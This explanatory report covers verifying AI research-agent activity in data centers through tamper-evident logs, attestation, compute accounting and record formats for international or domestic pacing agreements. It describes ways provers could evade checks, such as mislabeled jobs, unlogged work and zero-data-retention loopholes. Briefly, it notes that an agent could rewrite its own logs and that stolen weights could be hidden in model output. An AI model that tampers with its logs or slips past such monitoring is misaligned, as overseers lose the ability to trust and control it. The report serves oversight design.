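# Tamper-Evident Logging and Attestation of AI Agent Activity in Data Centers

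## The parties, the machines and the rule to be checked

Tamper-evident logging of AI agent activity records what AI systems do inside a data center so that others can detect any later change to the records. In attestation, a piece of hardware issues a signed statement of which software it is running, which gives a reader some grounds for trusting the program that wrote the records. Researchers have proposed combining the two so that states or companies that agree to limit AI research done by AI agents could check on one another. Many of the parts exist, some only as prototypes, and the pilots are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own test system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. As far as published sources show, no two rival states run the whole system today.

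The United Nations (2025) broadly defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why states might want it. A state that limits its own AI work while a rival secretly continues could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so neither will hold back on trust alone.

A less adversarial, domestic version is already planned. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies would hire outside auditors to monitor model safety, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed independent evaluators in the company to check figures such as how it divides its computing power. Unlike a rival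 government, an auditor whom a company invites in can count on some cooperation.

### What a research agent does

A research agent is a program wrapped around a language model. The model reads a task and proposes an action, such as editing a file or starting a job. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for many hours. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, distinguishes developer agents, which write software, from experimenter agents, which use code to find things out.

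OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were writing more of it and also putting much more effort into monitoring experiments and technical troubleshooting. High-level planning remained a tiny part of their output.

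On a typical day, a researcher might want to know whether a change to the training recipe helps. One agent writes the code for the change and launches a dozen small training runs, a second watches for crashes and restarts whatever fails, and a third tabulates the results while the researcher works on something else. People still step in often. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

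The volume of agent activity is already large. In mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organization for every human workday. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

### Training, inference and why the difference is not enough

Training makes a model and inference uses it. During training, chips process example data, measure the error in the model's predictions, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce that error. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the model produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

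In a large training run, the chips must keep combining their updates to the model, which puts a heavy load on the network between them. Inference usually needs less bandwidth. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the bandwidth between chips separated training from inference. "These chips do inference and no training" is therefore an attractive claim to verify, and Amodo lists it among its examples.

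The distinction between training and inference, though, misses too much of the research that agents do. When an agent reads, reasons or writes code, all of that is inference, perhaps by the same model that answers customers' questions and on the same chips. Its experiments do include training, but in many short runs and few long ones. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

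Even some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts at tasks before it can learn from their scores. A verifier who looked only for big training runs would therefore overlook most of the research.

### Inside the data center

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as warehouses of specialized chips that draw as much power as small cities. Five components of these sites matter for logging.

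The accelerator chips do the arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Google and Amazon also design their own kinds, and "GPU" here refers to all of them. Host computers, which have ordinary processors, sit beside the GPUs and feed them data. Hosts can also run the program around an agent, so an agent's commands may pass through a host while its model runs on the GPUs.

The job scheduler is the software that assigns chips to workloads and sets how long each workload can use them. It already holds much of the information a log would need, but it belongs to the party under suspicion.

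Internal network links connect the chips to one another, and outward links connect the site to the rest of the world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the outward links, on the grounds that the results of secret work have to leave the site somehow. The power supply offers cruder evidence, because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones regardless of what the log records.

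Computing power also moves quickly from one use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, and growth in similar work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, without anyone having to move a machine. A verifier who watched only one model or one part of the building would have seen a steep cut and missed most of the substitution.

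### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that runs the data center and must show that it kept the rule. The verifier checks the prover's claims and does not trust the prover. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. If the United States and China signed an agreement, an American company and the US government would together be the prover at an American site, and China would be the verifier. At a Chinese site, the two countries would switch roles.

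In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government allied with all its domestic companies, and that it wants to break the rules without getting caught. The paper also assumes that the verifier is another such alliance, which wants to steal the prover's model weights, code and data. Handing over the logs therefore won't work. The verifier needs evidence that the prover cannot fake, and the prover needs to provide it without revealing its secrets.

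Three cryptographic tools do much of the work.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

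A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. If a computer signs the line "job 4417 used 96,000 GPU-hours", anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that line. If the prover holds the secret key, the signature establishes only that the prover made the statement. Baker and colleagues therefore consider putting keys inside the chips, where the prover could not read or overwrite them without leaving evidence.

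A *commitment* lets the prover fix data now and reveal them later. The prover adds a long random number to Tuesday's job list, hashes the two together and sends the verifier only the hash. If the verifier asks for the list in June, the prover hands over the list and the number, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. Without the random number, the verifier could hash one plausible job list after another until one matched. In Cankaya's design, the verifier collects signed hashes, the prover keeps the readable originals, and the verifier later picks a random sample for examination in a secure facility.

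### Four claims about a record

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) sketch a database that records each workload's type, user, chip, GPU-hours, model and data. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. One of their invented entries is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours. Suppose a prover logs a job of that size as number 4417, run on 1,000 GPUs for four days in March and labeled "safety research". A verifier might want to establish four things about this job, which are easy to confuse with one another.

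If the prover commits to an entry in March and opens it in June, a matching hash shows that the entry has not changed since March. The entry could still have been false when the prover committed to it.

**The record is true** if it correctly states which code and model job 4417 ran, how long the job ran and how many chips it used. The verifier cannot confirm this by hashing and needs evidence from outside the record, such as the result of rerunning part of the job.

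The verifier also needs to establish that **the set of records is complete**, because checking the logged jobs cannot reveal a job that was never logged. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work in a known data center from data centers that the verifier doesn't know exist. Logs can help with undeclared work at known sites if the verifier has an independent measure of how busy the chips were. They cannot reveal a hidden data center, so inspectors or intelligence agencies have to find it.

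**The recorded work was permitted.** A prover can log everything faithfully and still break the rule, because the totals exceed the limit or because the work logged as "safety research" is work that the rule restricts. The second case is harder to judge. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define the restricted work but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly what improves a model. They would rather count some harmless work as restricted than let useful capabilities work go unrestricted.

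Success on one claim does little to make up for failure on another. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will cheat where detection is least likely, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They note an exception when a prover spreads small violations over several parts at once. Cryptography protects best against alteration, so a careful prover may leave the old records alone and cheat on completeness or labels.

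### The example facility

To make the methods easier to compare, this report uses the example of a facility with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second when it runs inference. The figures come from Cankaya and colleagues, who used them to estimate how much data a monitoring system would have to store. The token rate is realistic for Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported about 14,800 tokens a second from a server with eight similar GPUs, or 1,850 each. At full load, the site would produce 200 million tokens a second.

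Now add a rule: in any two weeks, at most 10% of the facility's GPU-hours may go to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so the arithmetic is

100,000 GPUs × 336 hours = 33.6 million GPU-hours,

and the allowance is 3.36 million. The prover could spend it by running 10,000 GPUs without a break, or by turning over the entire site to capabilities research for about a day and a half. Thirty-five jobs the size of number 4417 would use it up.

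The facility and its rule are illustrative, but the percentage is similar to those in current proposals. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a 10% cap on computing for AI research and development as an example of a limit that would apply whatever the circumstances. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap and roughly estimate that it would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year. In their sample disclosure, a company under no limit uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research, so a 10% cap would cut that work by more than four fifths.

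The total of 33.6 million GPU-hours includes the time when GPUs are idle. If the rule took 10% of the hours in actual use, a prover could raise its allowance by running pointless jobs on spare chips. Counting GPU-hours also has a drawback, because they measure only time. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A prover under a cap would have good reason to make its experiments more efficient and get more research out of the same 3.36 million GPU-hours.

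Running the agents themselves could use a large share of the allowance. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, at which $600 rents 200 to 400 GPU-hours. A thousand researchers who each used that much in a day would need 200,000 to 400,000 GPU-hours, and the allowance works out to 240,000 a day. This is a crude upper estimate, since customer prices include a margin and newer chips cost more per hour. Still, it suggests that a verifier would have to count the compute used by the agents as well as by their experiments.

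The rule concerns a total, but a verifier could not check it from totals alone. Cankaya expects aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, to be too coarse to expose covert development, and wants evidence that identifies each workload. In the example, a summary showing 3.3 million GPU-hours of declared capabilities research would look compliant, but the verifier would still need to check the jobs that make up the other 30.3 million GPU-hours for undeclared capabilities research.

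## How proposals moved from training runs to research agents, 2023 to 2026

The first detailed verification schemes would have missed most of those jobs, because their designers were looking for large training runs. In 2025 researchers widened the target to other large uses of chips, and in 2026 to the work of research agents.

### Looking for large training runs

In 2023, developers made their most capable models in single, very large training runs, so a rule about dangerous models could be written as a rule about those runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check such runs. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save the portion of a model's weights held in the chip's memory. The prover, the party being inspected, would also keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.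 Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each saved snapshot, the prover would have to produce the matching transcript, and the two sides would check that the training it described would have produced those weights. Chip-making countries would keep track of every chip so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

Shavit intended the scheme for governments overseeing their own companies and for countries checking one another. In both cases the prover is a *covert adversary*, a party that will break the rule only if it can appear to comply.

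Shavit acknowledged that the scheme would be useful only as long as the most advanced models required large training runs, and that it could not detect small ones. Research agents add another problem, because the weights of an agent's model stay fixed while the agent works. A snapshot of the weights could show that a chip held a permitted model, but not whether the model was answering a customer or helping to design its successor.

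A year later, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) had much the same target. It compared ten ways for states to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training, such as runs above a set number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform). Some methods need no cooperation from the suspected state, while others need its permission or special rules on hardware. The violations considered did not include research that stayed below the training threshold.

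In June 2025 a brief by scientific advisers to the United Nations listed the uses of a model at inference time among the things a party might want to verify. The next month, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argued that the political feasibility of an agreement between states can depend on whether they can verify it. Its scheme combines verification hardware with a data center that both sides have checked.

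Baker and colleagues, also writing about states, described six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They argued that, whatever the rule, much of the problem is identifying which models, data and code the prover used, so that the verifier can run the tests it wants. They covered both development and mass deployment, but only where thousands of chips run for months. Job 4417, with 1,000 GPUs for four days, falls well below that scale, but thirty jobs like it would use as much compute as 2,000 GPUs running for two months.

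In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that restricts dangerous research as well as training. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The draft sets its training limits in FLOP, which a verifier can estimate by tracking chips and checking their use. This method works less well for research, because a FLOP count doesn't show whether an experiment is dangerous.

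### Agents enter the plans

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. That month, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters and researchers, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for such coordination. The group presents its "Plan A" as a scenario but means it as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

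In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops new training runs, probably under *inference-only verification*, which checks that chips only run permitted models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", and frontier companies must publish their algorithms. Each side also keeps the ability to destroy the other's compute, but would lose its own by doing so.

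*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but barely explains how they would decide which uses to permit. This is a problem for logging because a verifier needs a rule to check the records against.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered some candidate rules, this time for American companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which a company may use its chips only to serve outside customers. Another option sets minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. At the example facility, that would leave 1.68 million GPU-hours every two weeks for everything else, half the allowance under the 10% rule.

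Another option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. To enforce this, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether that counted as conducting or assisting AI research, which the group thinks is doable with some iteration. Auditors would therefore need records of what the agents did, not just how much compute they used. They would also need such records to enforce the group's preferred long-term rule, a ceiling on the total risk that a company may create.

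On November 10 Lifland proposed *verified compute allocation disclosures*, in which companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as research and serving customers, and third-party auditors would check the reports. A week later Dean and Larsen turned the idea into a procedure. A company would classify each workload in its log as capabilities or non-capabilities work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as non-capabilities work. The log entry for a research job would point to the agent that started it. Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is too weak to verify an actual slowdown, when companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat, and propose further measures.

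### The software-overhang argument

Why should a verifier care about research compute at all, if developers still need a training run to turn research into a better model? Lifland answers with an argument about what happens while the training runs are on hold. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods.
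2. A rule that only delays training runs leaves researchers and their agents free to keep improving the software.
3. The improvements pile up unused, a stock that Lifland calls a *software overhang*. Developers could apply them in a sudden burst once they may train again, and in the meantime China could steal them or they could spread in other ways.
4. Pacing is therefore much more effective if it slows software progress too.
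5. To verify such a slowdown, auditors must account for research compute, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on hidden chips or report it under a false label.

Suppose that better software triples what developers can get from a given amount of compute each year. If a rule delays training for two years but doesn't slow research, the first new run will benefit from a ninefold improvement. If the rule also slows research so that each tripling takes two years, the improvement will be threefold. The tripling is only an assumption, but any steady rate of growth gives the same pattern, and the gap widens as the delay gets longer.

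The calculation probably overstates the burst because it treats every improvement as ready to use, and some methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Developers could not find out which ones fail without large runs, so a paused industry would accumulate many untested ideas along with the good ones. The overhang would be smaller than a count of research results suggests, though still far from zero.

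The risk of theft is a more defensible reason to limit research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that a thief can take a company's algorithms even if the company never builds or deploys a dangerous model. But *AI 2040 Plan A* would have companies give their algorithms away. A commenter in an online discussion of the plan thinks this is backwards and would instead restrict the spread of research knowledge, because they see slowing research as most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that openness makes verification easier and discourages capabilities research inside an international deal, but that it looks less desirable for the United States to publish everything alone. So the risk of theft supports research limits most strongly when one country acts alone.

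How far a limit on compute would slow software progress is also unclear. The AI Futures Project expects human researchers to keep making inference more efficient even if companies used all their compute for outside customers. Dean and Larsen think the year their 15% cap might gain is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement, which they call Plan S.

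A compute cap can also create its own overhang. Chips that companies move from research to serving customers still exist, and if an international agreement collapsed, developers could return them all to capabilities research at once. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder" and cites it as the reason for proposing mutually assured compute destruction. Lifland compares a research cap with a delay in training alone, and that comparison does not rule out this danger.

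The last step is the strongest. Lifland points out that restricting something else, such as which models may do research, would still require compute accounting, because auditors would have to know what all the chips were doing to confirm that no internal workload used a forbidden model. Lifland makes an exception for the extreme measure of switching the chips off. A government might also be able to rely on less technical methods. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing whistleblowers could be enough to check a company's allocation if the penalties for lying were harsh. That might work on an American company, but it is unlikely to work on a foreign state that punishes people who talk to inspectors.

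Lifland's argument is therefore a good reason to include research compute in the accounts. How low the cap should be and what should happen to the spare chips are separate questions.

### Inference first, or training too?

Plan A puts inference-only verification first and verified training later. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that inference-only verification could support a coordinated global pause, but warns against staking most technical and political effort on it. The alternative is *training verification*, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui calls this arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

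The best argument for starting with inference is speed. The AI Futures Project thinks that if states had made no preparations, each might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a time. Equipment that could confirm inference-only use would let data centers stay open and keep earning money. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists some fairly simple measures, such as unplugging cables between racks, limiting bandwidth, erasing memory periodically and recomputing a sample of outputs. Its author knew of no prototype that met the necessary thresholds, so the paper treats rapid deployment as an open question. A comment on the blog version of Cankaya's *A System Overview* also favors starting with inference, with audits of finished models to fill the gap until training verification is ready.

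If nobody has developed training verification by the time the pause is due to end, the parties must either extend the pause or resume training with no way to check it. Pressure to resume will grow as the software overhang grows. This is a reason to develop training and inference verification at the same time, even if inference checks go into service first.

Inference-only verification has a more basic weakness for research agents. Most of what an agent does is inference, so it could pass every check while using a permitted model. A rule that reserves all compute for outside customers would forbid this work inside the company, but auditors would have to know who the customer was. Even then, the AI Futures Project warns, a company could have an outside firm generate data and send it back. Training verification would detect the agents' experiments but miss their reading, reasoning and coding.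 A more useful claim to verify, which Amodo includes among its examples, is which model a company uses for its internal AI research. A verifier could use that to enforce a nine-month lag, but still wouldn't learn what the model was working on.

### Company auditors and rival governments

The proposals of August and November 2026 are written for domestic companies and their auditors, so they can use weaker technology. The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors, backed by the government, should be enough for domestic rules. Software-based proofs would add assurance, since a company could probably defeat them only by tampering with its own hardware, which the group considers unlikely. A state may well tamper and has more means of doing so, so the group wants stronger hardware for an international agreement, such as network taps (devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable).

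That hardware is not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) believes, in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that states that agreed to halt training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on one another with inspectors and satellites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states do not need to wait for better devices. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on compute use. This access would reveal far more of the agents' research than chip monitoring would, but it would also expose many secrets, so the main difficulty would be political rather than technical.

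Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification cannot settle who keeps the technological lead or who inspects facilities with military links. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Friedman expects Washington would most likely reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

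Partly for such reasons, some supporters now prefer to start with domestic regulation. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, favors regulating in the United States first and then inviting China to match it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so slowing domestic development could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

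Officials have so far been interested mostly in the domestic version, as in the White House's December announcement about outside auditors. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing dialogue with China on AI to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. Neither government appears to have publicly committed to exchanging records of what its research agents do.

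## What a record of agent activity contains and where it is captured

Before two parties can exchange such records, they must agree on what the records contain and which machine writes them. Suppose job 4417, the 96,000-GPU-hour run labeled "safety research", began when a researcher asked an agent to find out whether removing hacking tutorials from the training data makes a model less useful to attackers.

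The agent's program sends the instruction to an inference server, the machine that runs the model. The model outputs a request for the current training script, the program fetches it, and the model generates an edit. After several hundred exchanges like this, the agent submits training job 4417 to the scheduler, and the job runs on 1,000 GPUs for four days. The agent then reads the test scores and writes a page of findings. The facility's log lists the agent's whole session as job 4409.

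### Six places for a logger

A logger in the *harness*, the program around the model, can record nearly everything a human reader would want, including the instruction, any reasoning the model writes out, and each command and its result. It cannot measure chip use, and it can record the name of the requested model but cannot prove which weights produced the response. The operator can also rewrite the harness at will, and an agent with access to its own files might be able to as well. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that an agent's records of itself may be useful but cannot by themselves settle a dispute with a third party.

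One remedy is to move the logger out of the agent's reach. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) puts it in a proxy, a separate program that relays every request from the agent to its tools. The tools refuse all other connections, and each record includes a declared purpose. This works much better against a misbehaving agent than against a dishonest operator, who runs the proxy and, as Racioppi acknowledges, could suppress records before they receive an outside timestamp. The proxy also cannot catch misuse within the agent's permissions, because a permitted request to submit a job looks proper whatever the job is for. Mandato is still being built, and the paper gives a test plan but no results.

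The inference server handles the text of every model call. Agents usually resend the conversation so far with each call, so a logger on the server could reconstruct most of session 4409. It could also identify the weights in memory. But if the model outputs a command, the server has no direct evidence that the harness ran it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) addresses attackers who steal model weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking output. It suggests that the server hash its inputs, outputs and models and check the hashes against two ledgers, one of inference records and one of model versions. An attacker could still defeat the check by keeping some outputs out of the log, or by logging what the model would have written while sending something else.

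The job scheduler supplies the GPU-hours. For job 4417, it records the owner, the submitted code, the assigned chips, and the start and end times. It records much less about session 4409 because the inference server is one long job that may serve thousands of agents and customers at once. An auditor would have to estimate the session's share of the GPU-hours from its token count. An administrator could alter the scheduler's entries, or start work on some chips without using the scheduler.

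Below these programs, the host's operating system can log every file that a program opens and every connection it makes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that such logs are too fine-grained to show what an agent was doing. Job 4417 would appear as a huge number of file reads and GPU commands, much as a capabilities experiment would. Zhang's system, PunkGo, records whole actions, each with an actor, a target, a time and a hash of its contents. But anyone with full administrator rights could stop PunkGo, edit the stored records and rebuild the log to match. Zhang designed it for people who run agents on their own computers, where the administrator is the person the log protects, whereas the administrator in a data center works for the prover.

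The weights, data and instructions of every workload pass through the chips. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips could give a verifier more transparency than any other method. The numbers in a chip's memory aren't labeled with the researcher's request, though, so a logger would have to work out which model and code they belong to. How to do that when the prover has disguised them is an unsolved problem. A well-made chip would be hard for a prover to alter, but the verifier must trust whoever designed and built it. For example, if China were checking an American site full of Nvidia chips, it would have to trust an American company.

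A sensor outside the chip avoids that dependence but captures far less. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a coil around a GPU's power supply and fitted a detector to the current the GPU drew when idle or running inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. It is not designed to distinguish one inference request from another, so session 4409 could pass for customer traffic.

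The last place to capture activity is the outward network link. Traffic is normally encrypted when it crosses the edge of the site, so a tap there would record times, sizes and unreadable bytes. Cankaya and colleagues would place their tap just inside, after a gateway has decrypted the traffic, and would give the verifier only hashes. If the prover also encrypts its internal links, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the prover must keep the keys so that auditors can later read the data. Job 4417 could run for days without sending anything past the tap. But to send data out while avoiding the tap, the prover would need another physical way out of the building, which is much harder to arrange than changing a database.

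### Meaning against control

The records that are easiest to understand are thus mostly the ones the operator can most easily falsify. This is hard to avoid, because instructions and purposes exist only in people's heads and in software that the operator runs. The work reaches chips and cables only as numbers. In principle, someone could still reconstruct a good deal about the work from a chip's memory, but nobody has shown how to do this against a prover who is trying to prevent it.

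A verifier could collect records from several layers and check whether they agree. This works well for checking quantities, such as the number of GPUs a job used. If the prover changed the scheduler's entry for job 4417 from 1,000 GPUs to 100, no job would account for the power the other 900 drew over four days. The method works badly for checking a job's purpose, because the power readings would be the same if job 4417 was really capabilities research, and the network traffic might be too. The best evidence of purpose would be the agent's transcript, which only the harness and the inference server are well placed to record.

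### The fields a company would log

Dean and Larsen take most of their fields from the software layers. They divide the log into four types of workload. R&D covers experiments and training, and external inference serves customers. Internal inference includes evaluations, the company's own coding agents and the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. Monitoring covers models that check other workloads, for example for misuse. Every entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the time window. The other fields depend on the type:

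| Workload type | User | Model | Content | Does it feed into training? | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | No field | Code and datasets | No field | Workloads and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | API key or login | Yes | Tokens, and the transcript unless the customer has zero data retention | Yes | None |
| Internal inference | API key | Yes | Tokens, and the transcript unless zero data retention applies | Yes | R&D jobs it launched |
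| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens, and the transcript unless zero data retention covers the input | No field | Workloads it monitors |

An API key is a string that identifies an account to the inference server. Zero data retention is a promise not to keep what a customer sends or receives.

Session 4409 would be an internal inference entry and job 4417 an R&D entry. Linking them matters because the session used so much less computation than the experiment. At 2,000 tokens a second, one GPU generates 7.2 million tokens an hour. If the agent wrote that much during its session, its output took one GPU-hour, excluding input processing, while the experiment took 96,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who looked only for large entries would skip the session, although it contains the best account of what the experiment was for. With the link, an auditor who randomly selected job 4417 could go straight to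 the transcript, and one who found a suspicious transcript could find every experiment the agent launched.

Links between entries also expose careless omissions. If entry 4409 refers to job 4417 and the log has no such job, something is missing. But if the prover left out both entries, no unmatched reference would remain to show it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz make a related case for agents that work across the internet. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be canceled. The request went through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and three separate logs might not show whose mistake it was. In their design, all the records of a task share a trace identifier, and each record also identifies the one that led to it. Each participant records its own part, so the airline's record can contradict the agency's. Kühlewind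 and Birkholz concede that this fails if all the operators collude. In a data center, a single prover may run the harness, the inference server and the scheduler, and could falsify all their records without another firm's help. The verifier therefore needs at least one record from equipment that the prover does not control.

### Transcripts that nobody keeps

Some companies have promised not to keep the transcripts an auditor would most want to read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company does not retain eligible business customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them.

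The records kept under zero data retention are usually enough to count the compute. Inworld's *Data & regions*, for example, explains that the company still keeps the model, token counts, timestamps and API key identifiers for billing. An auditor could confirm how much inference an account used, but not what it was used for. A prover could exploit this by having a friendly outside firm run research agents under zero data retention, and the log would show a paying customer. Dean and Larsen's fields allow the same exception for internal inference, which is harder to justify because the company has no customer secrets to protect in that case.

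OpenAI has been testing a partial substitute with early customers. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests, because some dangers don't show in any single request. The checks report only the type and severity of a problem. The customer keeps control of the content and can choose to share it in an appeal. Someone could build a similar check to detect AI research, which also tends to show up over many requests. The verifier would then have to trust the checking software instead of the transcript. The present version is designed to catch misuse, not to enforce a research limit.

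### A format for single actions

Dean and Larsen's entries summarize whole workloads. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) instead proposes a common format for recording each action an agent takes. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In the draft's example, an agent that makes a single £500 payment leaves six records. Session 4409, with its several hundred exchanges, might leave a thousand.

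Each record has 12 mandatory fields. Eight of them identify the record, the agent, its software version and the session, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. Another rates how well the agent has proved its identity. Two more link the record to the previous one, by number and by hash, so that later edits can be detected. The last field shows whether the logger wrote the record before, during or after the action. Unlike a record written afterward, one written before the action can show that someone authorized it in advance.

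Sharif also distinguishes agents that record themselves from agents recorded by an independent component, and recommends independent recording for all but the two lowest levels of trust. If a crash interrupts the log, the agent must add an error record when it resumes so that the gap is visible.

The format omits some information that would help enforce a limit on research. It has no field for GPU-hours, only an optional estimate of cost in money. The model field is also optional and holds only a name. A record's "parent" is the previous record in the session, so it would not link job 4417 to session 4409. An agent must record handing work to another agent, but the draft has no equivalent for launching a training run. A company could add a job number to the details of an action, where the format allows extra fields.

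The records must also contain hashes of inputs and outputs rather than the raw data. An auditor could read session 4409 only if the prover had stored the text elsewhere and handed it over. The two formats would work best together, with Sharif's recording the steps inside the session and Dean and Larsen's recording the session and the experiment as workloads.

### A sample record

An entry for job 4417 might look like this. The values are invented and the fingerprints shortened. The fields for purpose and for models are additions to Dean and Larsen's list for R&D.

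| Field | Entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 4417 | Scheduler |
| Workload type | R&D | Owner's declaration |
| Declared purpose | Safety research: effect of removing hacking tutorials | Owner's declaration |
| Owner | Researcher 0312 | Scheduler |
| Parent job | 4409 (agent session) | Harness, passed to the scheduler |
| Jobs started | 4418 (tests of the finished model) | Scheduler |
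| Time window | March 9, 08:00 to March 13, 08:00 UTC | Scheduler |
| Chips | 1,000 H100 GPUs | Scheduler |
| GPU-hours | 96,000 | Chips multiplied by 96 hours |
| Code and data | train.py, fingerprint c81d…07fa; web-filtered-3, fingerprint 5e20…b94c | Hashes of the files |
| Starting model | base-7, fingerprint 9f3a…c07e | Hash of the weights |
| Resulting model | base-7-filtered, fingerprint 41bd…e652 | Hash of the weights |

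The version of the model that drove the agent belongs in the entry for session 4409.

The log can identify a model by its fingerprint, which is a hash of the model's weights. A name like "base-7" is less reliable because the operator could later give the same name to different weights. A large model fills many files, so the logging software can hash each file, put the hashes in a fixed order and hash the resulting list. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.

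Training changes the weights, so job 4417 starts with one fingerprint and ends with another, and each version saved along the way has its own. Rinberg and colleagues would give every saved version a separate entry in the model ledger. Rounding the weights to eight bits each to save memory also changes the fingerprint entirely, even though the model may behave almost exactly as before, so the log needs an entry that links the rounded version to the original.

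## Logs that reveal alteration

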